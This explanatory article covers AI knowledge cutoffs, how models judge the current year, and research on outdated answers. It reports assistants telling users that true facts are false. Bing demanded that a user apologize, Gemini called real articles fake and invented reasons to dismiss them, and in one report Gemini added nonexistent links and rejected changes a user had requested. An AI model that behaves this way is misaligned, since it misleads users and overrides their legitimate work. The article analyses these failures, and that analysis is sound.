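# Knowledge cutoffs and AI assistants that wrongly correct users about recent facts

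## What a knowledge cutoff is and what a wrong correction looks like

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that collection contains little or nothing. People keep using the model for months or years after that date, and usually the only effect is that the assistant's information is slightly out of date. But sometimes a user mentions something that happened after the cutoff, such as an election result or a new version of a program, and the assistant replies that it did not happen. A wrong correction is a reply that tells a user a true statement is false.

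A well-known early case dates from February 2023, about a week after Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Pringle (2023) described the exchange in the Fortune article *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. A user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was playing in the English town of Blackpool. Bing replied that the film was not showing yet because it was due out on 16 December 2022. It then gave the correct date but drew the wrong conclusion: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." Shortly afterwards it said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. The user had checked the calendar on a phone, so Bing suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or that the user had accidentally changed its date. Its closing recommendations to the user began with "Admit that you were wrong, and apologize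 for your behavior."

The evidence for this is screenshots that users posted. Microsoft did not dispute the screenshots in the reply Fortune printed. A spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

A model inevitably lacks facts from after its cutoff, but this does little harm if the user or a search engine can supply them. The model can also abstain, for example by answering "I can't tell whether the film is out yet." In that conversation, Bing instead told the user that the user was wrong, which a cutoff does not force a model to do.

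A gap in a model's knowledge can also go unnoticed. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model used older, less protective American thresholds and gave no hint that its information might be out of date, although the European Union had made 15 micrograms per decilitre its limit in February 2024. Llama didn't contradict anyone, so this wasn't a wrong correction, but the answer could still hurt someone.

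Assistants also need to correct users who are wrong. If the film really had been unreleased, Bing's first reply would have saved the user a trip to the cinema. An assistant that agrees with everything makes the opposite error of accepting false statements, and any fix for wrong corrections has to avoid making that error more common.

### Memory and context

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, in which a developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of web pages, books and code. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on instructions, sample conversations and people's preferences between answers. This turns the model into an assistant and shapes its behavior, including how readily it responds "I don't know".

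A model's memory is what it can recall after training without being given any text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's context is the text it receives while it works. This includes the user's messages, any documents, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, often with today's date. Many assistants also have search tools, which add the results of the model's queries to its context.

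A model's memory stays fixed once training ends, but its context can include information from the same day. Bing must have got the current date from its context, since text collected beforehand could not have included the fact that a particular user would be typing on 12 February 2023. The chatbot therefore had both the release date and the current date, which was enough to answer correctly, but it put them in the wrong order.

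Pęzik and colleagues give two reasons for not continually updating a model's knowledge. Retraining a large model is often impractical, and training a finished one on new text risks catastrophic forgetting, where the additions damage knowledge or abilities the model already had. Developers therefore mostly leave a model as it is until they release the next one, and rely on search for anything newer. For example, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro and advises developers who need more recent information to switch on the search tool.

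### The stated cutoff, the effective cutoff and the release date

The stated cutoff is the date that a developer publishes. It always comes before the release because the developer still has to train and test the model after gathering the text, which can take a couple of months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026. The gap was longer for GPT-6 Astra, which has a cutoff of 30 April 2026 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and launched on 8 September according to the *GPT-6 Astra* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

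The gap can be far larger when a developer bases new models on an old one. In a training-data summary for the European market, Google (2026) explains that each later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family is based on Gemini 3 Pro. That model was already ten months behind when it was released in November 2025, and one early tester could not persuade it that the year was 2025. Some of the later models inherited its cutoff, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model for high-volume work. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists Flash-Lite's cutoff as January 2025, and Google's release log for developers dates its full release to 7 May 2026, when it was already fifteen months out of date.

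The table counts whole months from the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Gap on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | 13 August 2026 | 4 months (18 for some subjects) | 8 months (22 for some subjects) |
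| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 15 months | 22 months |

The last column matters more to a user than the one before it, and its figures get worse every day. AWS has committed to keeping GPT-6 Astra available until at least 8 September 2027, when the model's knowledge cutoff will be more than sixteen months old. Newer models keep arriving, but older ones stay in use. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, but they still included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the supported models on 16 November. Someone using a product built on Flash-Lite has no obvious way of knowing that its knowledge stops in January 2025.

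The entry for Gemini 3.7 Flash has two dates because a single one would mislead. Google DeepMind's model card (a developer's fact sheet), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date when its knowledge of that subject thins out, and here it can be fourteen months before the stated cutoff. Google probably trained an older base model further on newer text that covered some fields and not others.

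Anthropic handles the same problem by publishing two dates for each model, one for the end of its training data and another, often earlier, for its "reliable" knowledge. The two dates are the same for Claude Fable 5.1 but differed for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* page lists July 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's training data, while *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a marketing blog's compilation from developers' pages, gives February 2025 as its reliable date.

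Even without such patchy updates, a model's knowledge tends to fade before the official date. People keep writing about an event for years, so when training text is collected, the most recent months have the least written about them. The collections also contain many old pages. Pęzik and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues, who traced early effective cutoffs to outdated material in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and to duplicates that developers had failed to remove.

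### Locating a cutoff by asking about dated events

A model's published cutoff date can be wrong for a given subject or missing, so Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz built LLMLagBench to measure cutoffs by testing the models themselves. The benchmark consists of 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week.

The researchers grouped about 80,000 news items by story, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from the articles. The researchers checked every question by hand and kept those that nobody could have answered before the event. They kept "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" (the actor died on 8 January 2024) but rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday always falls on 5 May.

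Each model tested received the questions with instructions to answer concisely, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" when that was true. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers from 0 to 2 against the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with two human annotators' grades (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and looked for sudden drops using an algorithm called PELT. It divides the series into segments in which the scores stay close to their average, and adds a penalty for each extra cut so that ordinary noise does not produce one. The researchers don't have to specify the number of drops in advance.

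Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024 and then fell, which matches xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before Anthropic's declared cutoff. The most surprising case the researchers discuss was GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Its scores dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024.

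Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early, partial drop like Claude's may reflect separate phases of training, but their own results give some reason for doubt. Eleven models from nine developers show a drop in the second half of February 2023, and it would be odd for all nine to have changed their training data in the same fortnight. It seems at least as likely that the questions changed around that date, or that some source of web text shared by all the developers did. The later drops vary from model to model, so they are easier to trust as cutoffs.

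The benchmark also recorded how often each model declined to answer. All of them had instructions to write "I don't know" when they did not know. On questions about events after each model's last detected drop, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and Grok-4 declined 77% of the time, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the time and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, only 13%.

Two closely related models had similar gaps in their knowledge but differed greatly in how readily they declined to answer, which suggests that post-training strongly affects this behavior. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly every question about events in 2025 and attempted only 15 answers, all of them wrong. The other model, from the Polish PLLuM family, is the same Mistral model after further training. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it scored zero on 81% and full marks on 8%. Pęzik and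 colleagues attribute the full marks to lucky guesses and grading errors.

None of these figures measures how often models wrongly correct users, because the testers asked questions rather than making statements that a model could deny. The published figures also don't distinguish between the things a model may be doing when it fails to decline, such as inventing an answer, guessing correctly or rejecting the question's premise. Rejecting the premise is mentioned as a source of grading error. When asked for the date of George Foreman's death (21 March 2025), a model might reply that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", and the grader might give that a high score because it sounds reasonable. For a user who had just read the obituary, that reply would be a clear case of wrong correction.

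### Why a model's own account of its cutoff is unreliable

Asking an assistant for its cutoff is an unreliable way to find it. Pęzik and colleagues asked the models in their study for their cutoffs and compared the answers with the developers' dates. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, nearly three years before OpenAI's stated cutoff and two years before its scores dropped.

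The comparison includes the developer's cutoff date for 23 of the models. Six of those models gave the same month as their developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier one.

A model has no record of its training. When someone asks for its cutoff, it generates a likely-sounding date from patterns in text, and much of the text about cutoffs that existed during its training concerned older models. September 2021 is the cutoff that OpenAI declared for GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT, which people discussed widely online. That may well be where GPT-OSS-120B's answer came from, though Pęzik and colleagues leave open whether the cause was overcautious post-training or poor self-assessment. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, the makers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, have given a simpler reason, which is that they do not train their models to identify themselves.

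Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may claim a cutoff earlier than its real one and still invent details about events long after the real date. Developers who want an assistant to state its cutoff correctly can write the date into the system prompt, so the model only has to read it.

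## How a model judges what year it is

A language model has no clock, so unless its context includes today's date, it can only guess the year from its training text. If that text ends in January 2025, the model will tend to guess 2024 or 2025 for as long as people use it. Some wrong corrections happen because the model assumes it is still 2024 and concludes that an event a user reports from 2025 can't have happened yet.

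### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case involved Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. He tried Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Karpathy's account in the review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, and a TechCrunch report, which BusinessGhana republished, quotes some of the model's replies.

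Karpathy told the model that it was 17 November 2025, and Gemini accused him of trying to trick it. He gave it news articles, images and Google Image Search results. Gemini called them all fake, argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and listed "dead giveaways" such as tiny details in thumbnails. Eventually Karpathy noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model ran its own searches and wrote, "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong." It confirmed headlines he had already given it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologized for "gaslighting" him.

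The model had no internal clock that could be wrong. It generated both that explanation and the dead giveaways after the fact, and neither is good evidence of what went on inside it. The giveaways are more worrying, because when Karpathy showed Gemini contrary evidence, it went beyond repeating what it remembered and produced specific reasons for dismissing real documents. People rarely need an assistant to tell them the year, but dismissing an article about a drug recall in the same way could do harm.

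It is less clear how much the episode reveals about the released version of Gemini 3, because Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, Gemini was following its developer's text over its user's. With no date in the prompt, the model had only its training data to rely on, which is TechCrunch's explanation.

### A typo, a bug or a hypothetical

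Users had reported similar behavior from the previous model, Gemini 2.5, on Google's developer forum that spring. One thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), includes the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. A user's script had produced output dated 2025, and Gemini attributed the date to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, Gemini apologized for a "significant mistake" and said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

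The user then told Gemini that today was 3 April 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini considered four explanations: a typo, which it rated most likely; a user who sincerely believed it was 2025; a test of its awareness of the date; and a wrongly set clock. It did not consider that its own date might be outdated. It replied that today was 3 April 2024 "according to my internal system clock and calendar data". Gemini presumably took the day and month from the user and only the year from its training.

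In another thread, *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a user sent Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date, 29 March 2025. Gemini called the date hypothetical and Donald Trump's presidency speculative. It went along with the information, but only as part of an imagined scenario, which is not quite the same as telling the user that a statement is false.

Gemini 3 did this too. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes its reasoning from early 2026. In it, when asked about the leading language models, Gemini described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real models, as speculative. When asked about a show that the vice president had hosted from the White House, it called its search results "almost certainly simulated". Its answers were nearly always reasonable, so someone who read only those would not have noticed. Mowshowitz mentions a user of the code editor Cursor who saw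 Gemini doubt that it was November 2025 in a substantial fraction of sessions.

A model that doubts the date can also make mistakes in its task. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* (2026), a user showed the model a log containing a 2026 date. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it, and rejected the changes the user had requested. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user was converting a website with Google's coding tool Antigravity when Gemini offered to add references about a war. It added links that did not exist, then explained why it had treated 2026 as the future.

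Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may revert to its training data when a developer sets up a hypothetical scenario that contradicts real-world facts, such as one in which crabs have never existed. A true statement about 2026 can contradict the training data just as directly, even though it isn't hypothetical.

Sometimes a model is right to suspect a simulation, because developers and researchers test models in artificial environments. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes tests in which internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Most models considered this possibility in a majority of runs, but all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. A rule against ever suspecting a simulation would therefore make models wrong in such tests. The narrower mistake in the Gemini cases was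 treating an ordinary recent date as a sign that something was artificial.

The forum reports come from people who had run into trouble, so they don't show how common the problem is. Some of those people were using Google's AI Studio, where, according to one forum member, models have no tools unless the user enables them. Other companies' models make the same mistake. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* (2026), run by an AI vendor, asked ten models what year it was. Five answered 2024, two answered 2025 and three gave the correct year, 2026. OpenAI's o3 got it right by citing a date at the top of the conversation, 27 March 2026. Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 2024, citing its knowledge cutoff, and Gemini 3 Flash also answered 2024, citing its "internal clock". One question to ten models is thin evidence, but the stated reasons are informative because, of these three models, only the one that cited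 a written date got the year right.

### A correct date followed by wrong reasoning

Giving a model the date does not always help. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, Gemini was reviewing a user's document and correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025. It then objected that the document referred to future events, citing fires in southern California in January 2025, articles published that January and March, and web pages the writer had accessed on 1 April. All of these dates fall before 3 April. Gemini asked whether the document was meant as a scenario set in the near future.

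Bing had made the same kind of mistake about the *Avatar* film. In January 2026, Futurism (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, had given the current year as "2025 (as of early 2026)". In all three cases, the answer includes the right date, but its conclusion fits an earlier date.

### Two measures of a model's current year

A possible explanation is that a model has at least two current years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) compares the year that a model's grammar implies with the year the model states when asked.

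To find the implied year, the researchers gave a model a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" treat 1960 as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. (They grouped present and future because English often uses the same verb form for both.) They repeated this for every year in a range. The implied year, which they call the associative current year, is the first year *y* for which

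p<sub>y</sub>(was, were) < p<sub>y</sub>(is, are, will).

Those five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring all other words loses little. The switch from past to present also appeared with other wordings, including ones where the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2021."

The stated year, or declarative current year, is simpler. The researchers used ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most likely answer to each, and rounded the average to the nearest whole year.

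In the finished assistants studied, both measures came within about a year of the training data's cutoff. Anyone testing such a model from the outside would reasonably conclude that it had a single estimate of the current year.

### Where the two years come from

The implied year comes from pretraining. The researchers measured it in 13 base models (models that have had pretraining but no post-training), and it differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It was too early in eight models, exactly right in four and too late in one. An older method by Cheng and colleagues, which looks for the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2022 April there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but the implied date for one model, OLMo 2 7B, was January 2029, five years after its cutoff, so the method is good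 on average but not safe to rely on for a single model.

OLMo 2 is useful to researchers because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data as well as the model. It was pretrained in two stages, first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, better-curated one. Between the stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples of the training text. Counting only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Counting years and verbs that appeared in the same sentence implied 2017 and 2023. The models had evidently learned how people write about years, and post-training changed this little.

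The year a model states, by contrast, is barely consistent before post-training. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. Developers begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. After that step, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%.

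To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the model on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data, the model's answers still agreed with one another but settled on 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the stated year moved by the same amount, to within a year. So the fine-tuning teaches a model to answer the question consistently, and the years in the examples largely determine the answer.

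The two measures also depend on different internal processes. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity that carried the past-or-future information, at the last piece of the year's text. Copying the value along that direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changed the verb's tense to match the first year. This resembles how models recall facts, with the year as the entity and the tense as one of its attributes. To find what produced the stated year, the researchers disabled parts of the network in turn, but they found no set of parts that mattered across different wordings of the question.

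### Attempts to change the year

If the two years are separate, changing one may leave the other where it was. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on versions of OLMo 2 1B in three ways:

- They wrote "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt.
- They fine-tuned the model on the examples with shifted years.
- They edited the weights, altering a small part of the network directly. One kind of edit targeted the stated year and another the implied year.

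The prompting test covered 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. A model fine-tuned with a similar line in its system prompt stated the exact target year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

The table shows the results for five target years. Each cell gives the stated year followed by the implied year.

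| Method | 1988 | 2017 | 2029 | 2041 | 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after training with one | 1988 / 2022 | 2017 / 2020 | 2029 / 2029 | 2041 / 2024 | 2223 / 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2041 / 2040 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Weight edit for the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2017 / 2022 | 2029 / 2022 | 2041 / 2020 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Weight edit for the implied year | 2023 / 1988 | 2022 / 2017 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2041 | 2022 / 2223 |

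Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that none of the methods shifts both years at once. That is fair for the range as a whole, but an assistant usually needs to be moved forward by only a year or two, and rarely to 1988 or 2223. When the target was 2029, prompting and fine-tuning each brought both measures within a year of it. With prompting, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target was, so nearly all of the 351 targets were out of reach. The 1.7% figure is therefore strong evidence that a prompt cannot shift this model to 1988, but much weaker evidence about whether a prompt can shift it from 2023 to 2025.

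The successes at 2029 and 2041 may be weaker than they look too, because the implied year is only the point where the probabilities of past and future tense first cross. The researchers also scored how closely a model's tenses fitted a clean switch at the target year, with zero as a perfect fit. The model fine-tuned towards 2041 scored 1.24. If the score uses natural logarithms, that is worse than the score of about 0.69 for a model that gives past and future even odds in every year. The weight edit for the implied year scored 0.02 for the same target.

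Prompting gave mixed results in larger and newer models. In three of the Chinese Qwen 3.5 models, the stated year matched the prompted year every time. In the largest of them, with 27 billion parameters, the implied year matched for 53.3% of targets, the best result for any model, but in the other two it matched for about 1%. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the implied year matched more often than the stated year, for 39.9% of targets compared with 23.1%. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and the gap between the two match rates was much wider in some models than in others.

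### From verb tense to wrong corrections

The study suggests how a model could state today's date correctly and still reason as if it were earlier. A line in the system prompt changes the year the model states, but associations from pretraining still place recent years in the future. Gemini 2.5 could then give the date as 3 April 2025 and mistake a citation from March 2025 for a prediction. An implied year that is too early might also explain a case that van Adrichem and colleagues cite. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison found that Google's image model Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

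This goes beyond what the researchers tested. They measured verb tenses, not how often models contradict users, and they did not test the Gemini models in these reports. They cite Karpathy's episode as a reason for studying the question but do not claim to explain it.

One of their own results also counts against the simplest version of the idea. They gave OLMo 2 fragments that named an event instead of a year, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. The model mostly continued in the past tense, even for events after its cutoff. If the implied year alone determined the tense, the model should have used the future tense for those events. Users who mention an election or a death often don't give the year, so the tense measure may have little bearing on those conversations. It seems more relevant where a year is written out, as in the log file and the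 citations.

Some of the errors may not depend on an implied year, because models also put dates in the wrong order. One of the AI Overviews in Futurism's report correctly gave the current year as 2026 but gave next year as 2028 and the year after next as 2027. Bing's error about the *Avatar* film could be the same kind of mistake. A better test would be to edit the implied year in a model that wrongly corrects users and see whether it does so less often. Van Adrichem and colleagues have shown that such edits are possible, at least in a small model.

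For now, the usual advice is to put the date in the system prompt. This affects more than the year the model states, and not always usefully. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that changing the date altered whether models correctly answered questions unrelated to it. The users in *Time craziness from the past* disagreed about whether the advice works. One wrote that Gemini 2.5 ignored a date in its system instructions. Another reported that it gave the date correctly and worked out on 17 April that a 20-day experiment begun on 1 April had three days left. But both tasks only require the model to use a date it has been given, so they don't show whether it would accept news from that month as true.

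## Why old facts win over newer ones, from place names to software versions

Knowing the date does not help a model that answers from an outdated part of its memory. Training data contains pages from many years, so a model often learns both an old fact and its replacement. The temporal default is the tendency to answer with the old fact even though the model has also learned the newer one. A gap, where the newer fact was absent from the training data or too rare for the model to learn, gives the user the same outdated answer but has a different cause.

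Models probably favor old facts because more text states them. Suppose a town belonged to one province for twenty years, then moved to another province six months before a developer stopped collecting training text. Nearly every page about the town names the old province, and few of those pages will ever be updated. A model trained to predict that text will tend to name the old province too. The studies that measure this tendency most directly did not count how often each fact appears in the training data, so this explanation is still an inference.

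An outdated answer becomes a wrong correction when the user has already stated the newer fact. Most research covers only outdated answers, because testers ask models questions and score the replies. The clearest reports of models denying newer facts come from software developers, who often work with new version numbers.

### Vietnam's merged provinces

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Eleven stayed as they were, and the other 52 merged into 23 new ones. The reform also abolished all 696 districts and cut the number of wards and communes from 10,035 to 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the reform to test whether language models apply a change they have learned about. The reform suits this test because it took effect on a known day, official tables list the correct answers, and some places did not change.

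In the main test, each model answered short questions in Vietnamese about old addresses. One question was which province Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, belongs to. The answer has been Ho Chi Minh City since the reform. The test covers 80 places whose province was merged into one with a different name, and 40 whose province kept its name.

Each question had a plain version, a version that began "As of" followed by a month and year after the reform, and a version that began "After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units". Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the 80 places when the question mentioned the reorganization.

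The 40 other places, whose provinces kept their names, show whether a model is using knowledge or only responding to a hint in the opening words. A model could infer from those words that something must have changed and name a neighboring province, but it would then do the same for these 40 places.

As a finer control, the full benchmark of 7,995 questions groups places by whether their province changed and whether their ward changed. Phan and Nguyen gave it to seven small models that did not know about the reform. The models answered 73–91% of questions correctly where neither had changed. Where both had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly and gave the old answer 88–95% of the time, so most of their errors were outdated rather than random. Their high scores on unchanged places don't show that they knew Vietnamese geography, because each of those questions included the name of the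 unit it asked about, and a model only had to repeat that name.

### What the models that knew about the reform answered

Of the 67 models in the main test, 20 reached the threshold for knowledge of the reform. The true number is probably higher, because two others also reached it but returned too many empty replies to count. Of the 20, 14 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to the plain questions. Adding "As of" and a date to the questions, which does not reveal that anything has changed, raised that share to 100% for six of the 20.

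Without any hint, OpenAI's GPT-6 named the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into others. But when Phan and Nguyen asked about a ward in one of those provinces, it was among the 14 models that rarely gave the new province. GPT-6 had learned about the mergers but did not apply them to places within the old provinces.

The 11% figure makes some models look worse than they are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province alone in only 2% of its answers, but it mentioned the new province in 86%. Usually it named the old province and then added that it had merged, which is a reasonable reply to someone holding an old address. An answer that names only the old province is more worrying because it doesn't tell the reader about the merger. Among the 14 models, the share of these answers ranged from 14% for Fable 5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5.

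The other six models did better, but none did so reliably. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B gave the new province alone 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 52% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 51%. Nine of the 13 Claude releases in the study had knowledge of the reform, but only Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone more than 10% of the time. Newer models are not always better, since Haiku 5.5, the smaller model in the same series, also stayed at or below 10%.

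A question that names an abolished district could be about the old map, in which case the old province is a correct answer. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names, with no district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers, so the ambiguity seems to explain these two models' earlier answers. It does not explain the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, which still gave the old province for 82% of the ward names that had also existed before the reform. Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%.

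Hints about the date make some models less accurate on places whose province kept its name. With either hint, the accuracy of the Chinese models Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 on these places fell by 18 to 21 percentage points because they assigned them to a neighboring province. In the full benchmark, mentioning the reorganization cut Haiku 5.5's accuracy on unchanged places from 99% to 33% for some types of question. The accuracy of GPT-6 and the larger Claude models that had learned about the reform changed by no more than three points in the main test.

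Mentioning the reorganization also helped models that didn't know about it. MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, rose from 0% to 43% with that hint, presumably by guessing a plausible merger. Models like it stayed at 8% or below when given a date instead, so the date is the fairer test of what a model had learned.

### A date in the question or in the system prompt

Most developers who give a model the date put it in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen compared this with putting the date in the question. They asked about 80 places without naming the old province, so a model could not copy it from the question. The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province.

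| Where the date appeared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| System prompt ("Today is…") | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; 31% for Claude Opus 4.7; 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Question ("As of…") | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

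Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the question included a date. It helped much less when the date was in the system prompt, and on plain questions models still defaulted to the old province. Sonnet 5.5 did worse with reasoning. The share of plain questions it answered with only the new province fell from 51% to 9%, and many of its answers named both provinces, with the old one first.

The two placements in the table also differ in wording, so Phan and Nguyen tested the other combinations with the models' reasoning turned off. Moving the "Today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models, so position matters even when the wording stays the same. Using "As of" in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly worse.

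Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as information about the present, but a date in the question as the period being asked about. This would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a prompt can change the year a model states without changing the year its verb tenses imply, though neither study tests the connection. Putting the date near the question, in an earlier message or a tool result, was not enough to prevent outdated answers. Models without reasoning still named only the old province in 69–99% of answers.

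Giving models a date tool helped even less. Five of six models without reasoning never used it unless instructed to. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29% of the questions but still answered with the old province every time.

Muse-Glimmer shows that a date outside the question can help a model give the newer answer. Its chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every conversation, includes its knowledge cutoff and today's date. In the main test, it named only the new province 55% of the time with this text and 9% without it. Meta may have trained the model with this text, which would have taught it to use the date.

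An old date in the system prompt can also stop a model from using newer knowledge. Opus 5.5 named only the old province in 6% of its answers to the main questions, but in at least 80% when the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025. Most other models gave old answers anyway, so an old date made little difference. For a model like Opus 5.5, forgetting to update the date may do more harm than leaving it out.

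Phan and Nguyen planned the main test in advance but added the experiments on where the date appears later. The results come mostly from single runs, and they estimate that testing 80 places can reveal only differences of about 20 points or more. The difference between putting the date in the system prompt and putting it in the question was 74 points for GPT-6 without reasoning, but only 8 points for Tencent's HY4, which could be chance.

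### Officeholders

Vietnam's reform changed thousands of facts at once, shortly before many of the models' cutoffs. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that happened one at a time. Its 8,746 changes come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches who took over between 2010 and 2024.

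Hossain and colleagues call the problem parametric temporal conflict, and they define it by the probabilities that a model gives to two names:

*P*(old name | question) > *P*(new name | question)

*P*(new name | question with date) ≫ *P*(old name | question with date)

The question has the form "Who is the [role] of [place or organization]?" and the date falls within the newer person's term. The researchers averaged the log probability over the pieces of each name so that long names were not at a disadvantage. They also set aside cases where the newer name remained very unlikely even with a date, since the model had probably not learned it.

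Across the four base models tested, the rate of conflict among the remaining cases ranged from 4.1% in the smallest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to 10.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are much lower than those in the Vietnam study, but the two studies measure different things. Many of the officeholders had been in their posts for years before the cutoff, so text naming them had time to accumulate in the training data.

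The study also shows that the problem is often a gap in the model's knowledge instead. Llama gave the older name a higher probability in about 4,700 cases, more than half of the total, but only 596 of these met the full definition. In the rest, the newer name was too unlikely even with a date, or the date did not put it clearly ahead. Adding a date to the question would therefore have helped little in most of these cases.

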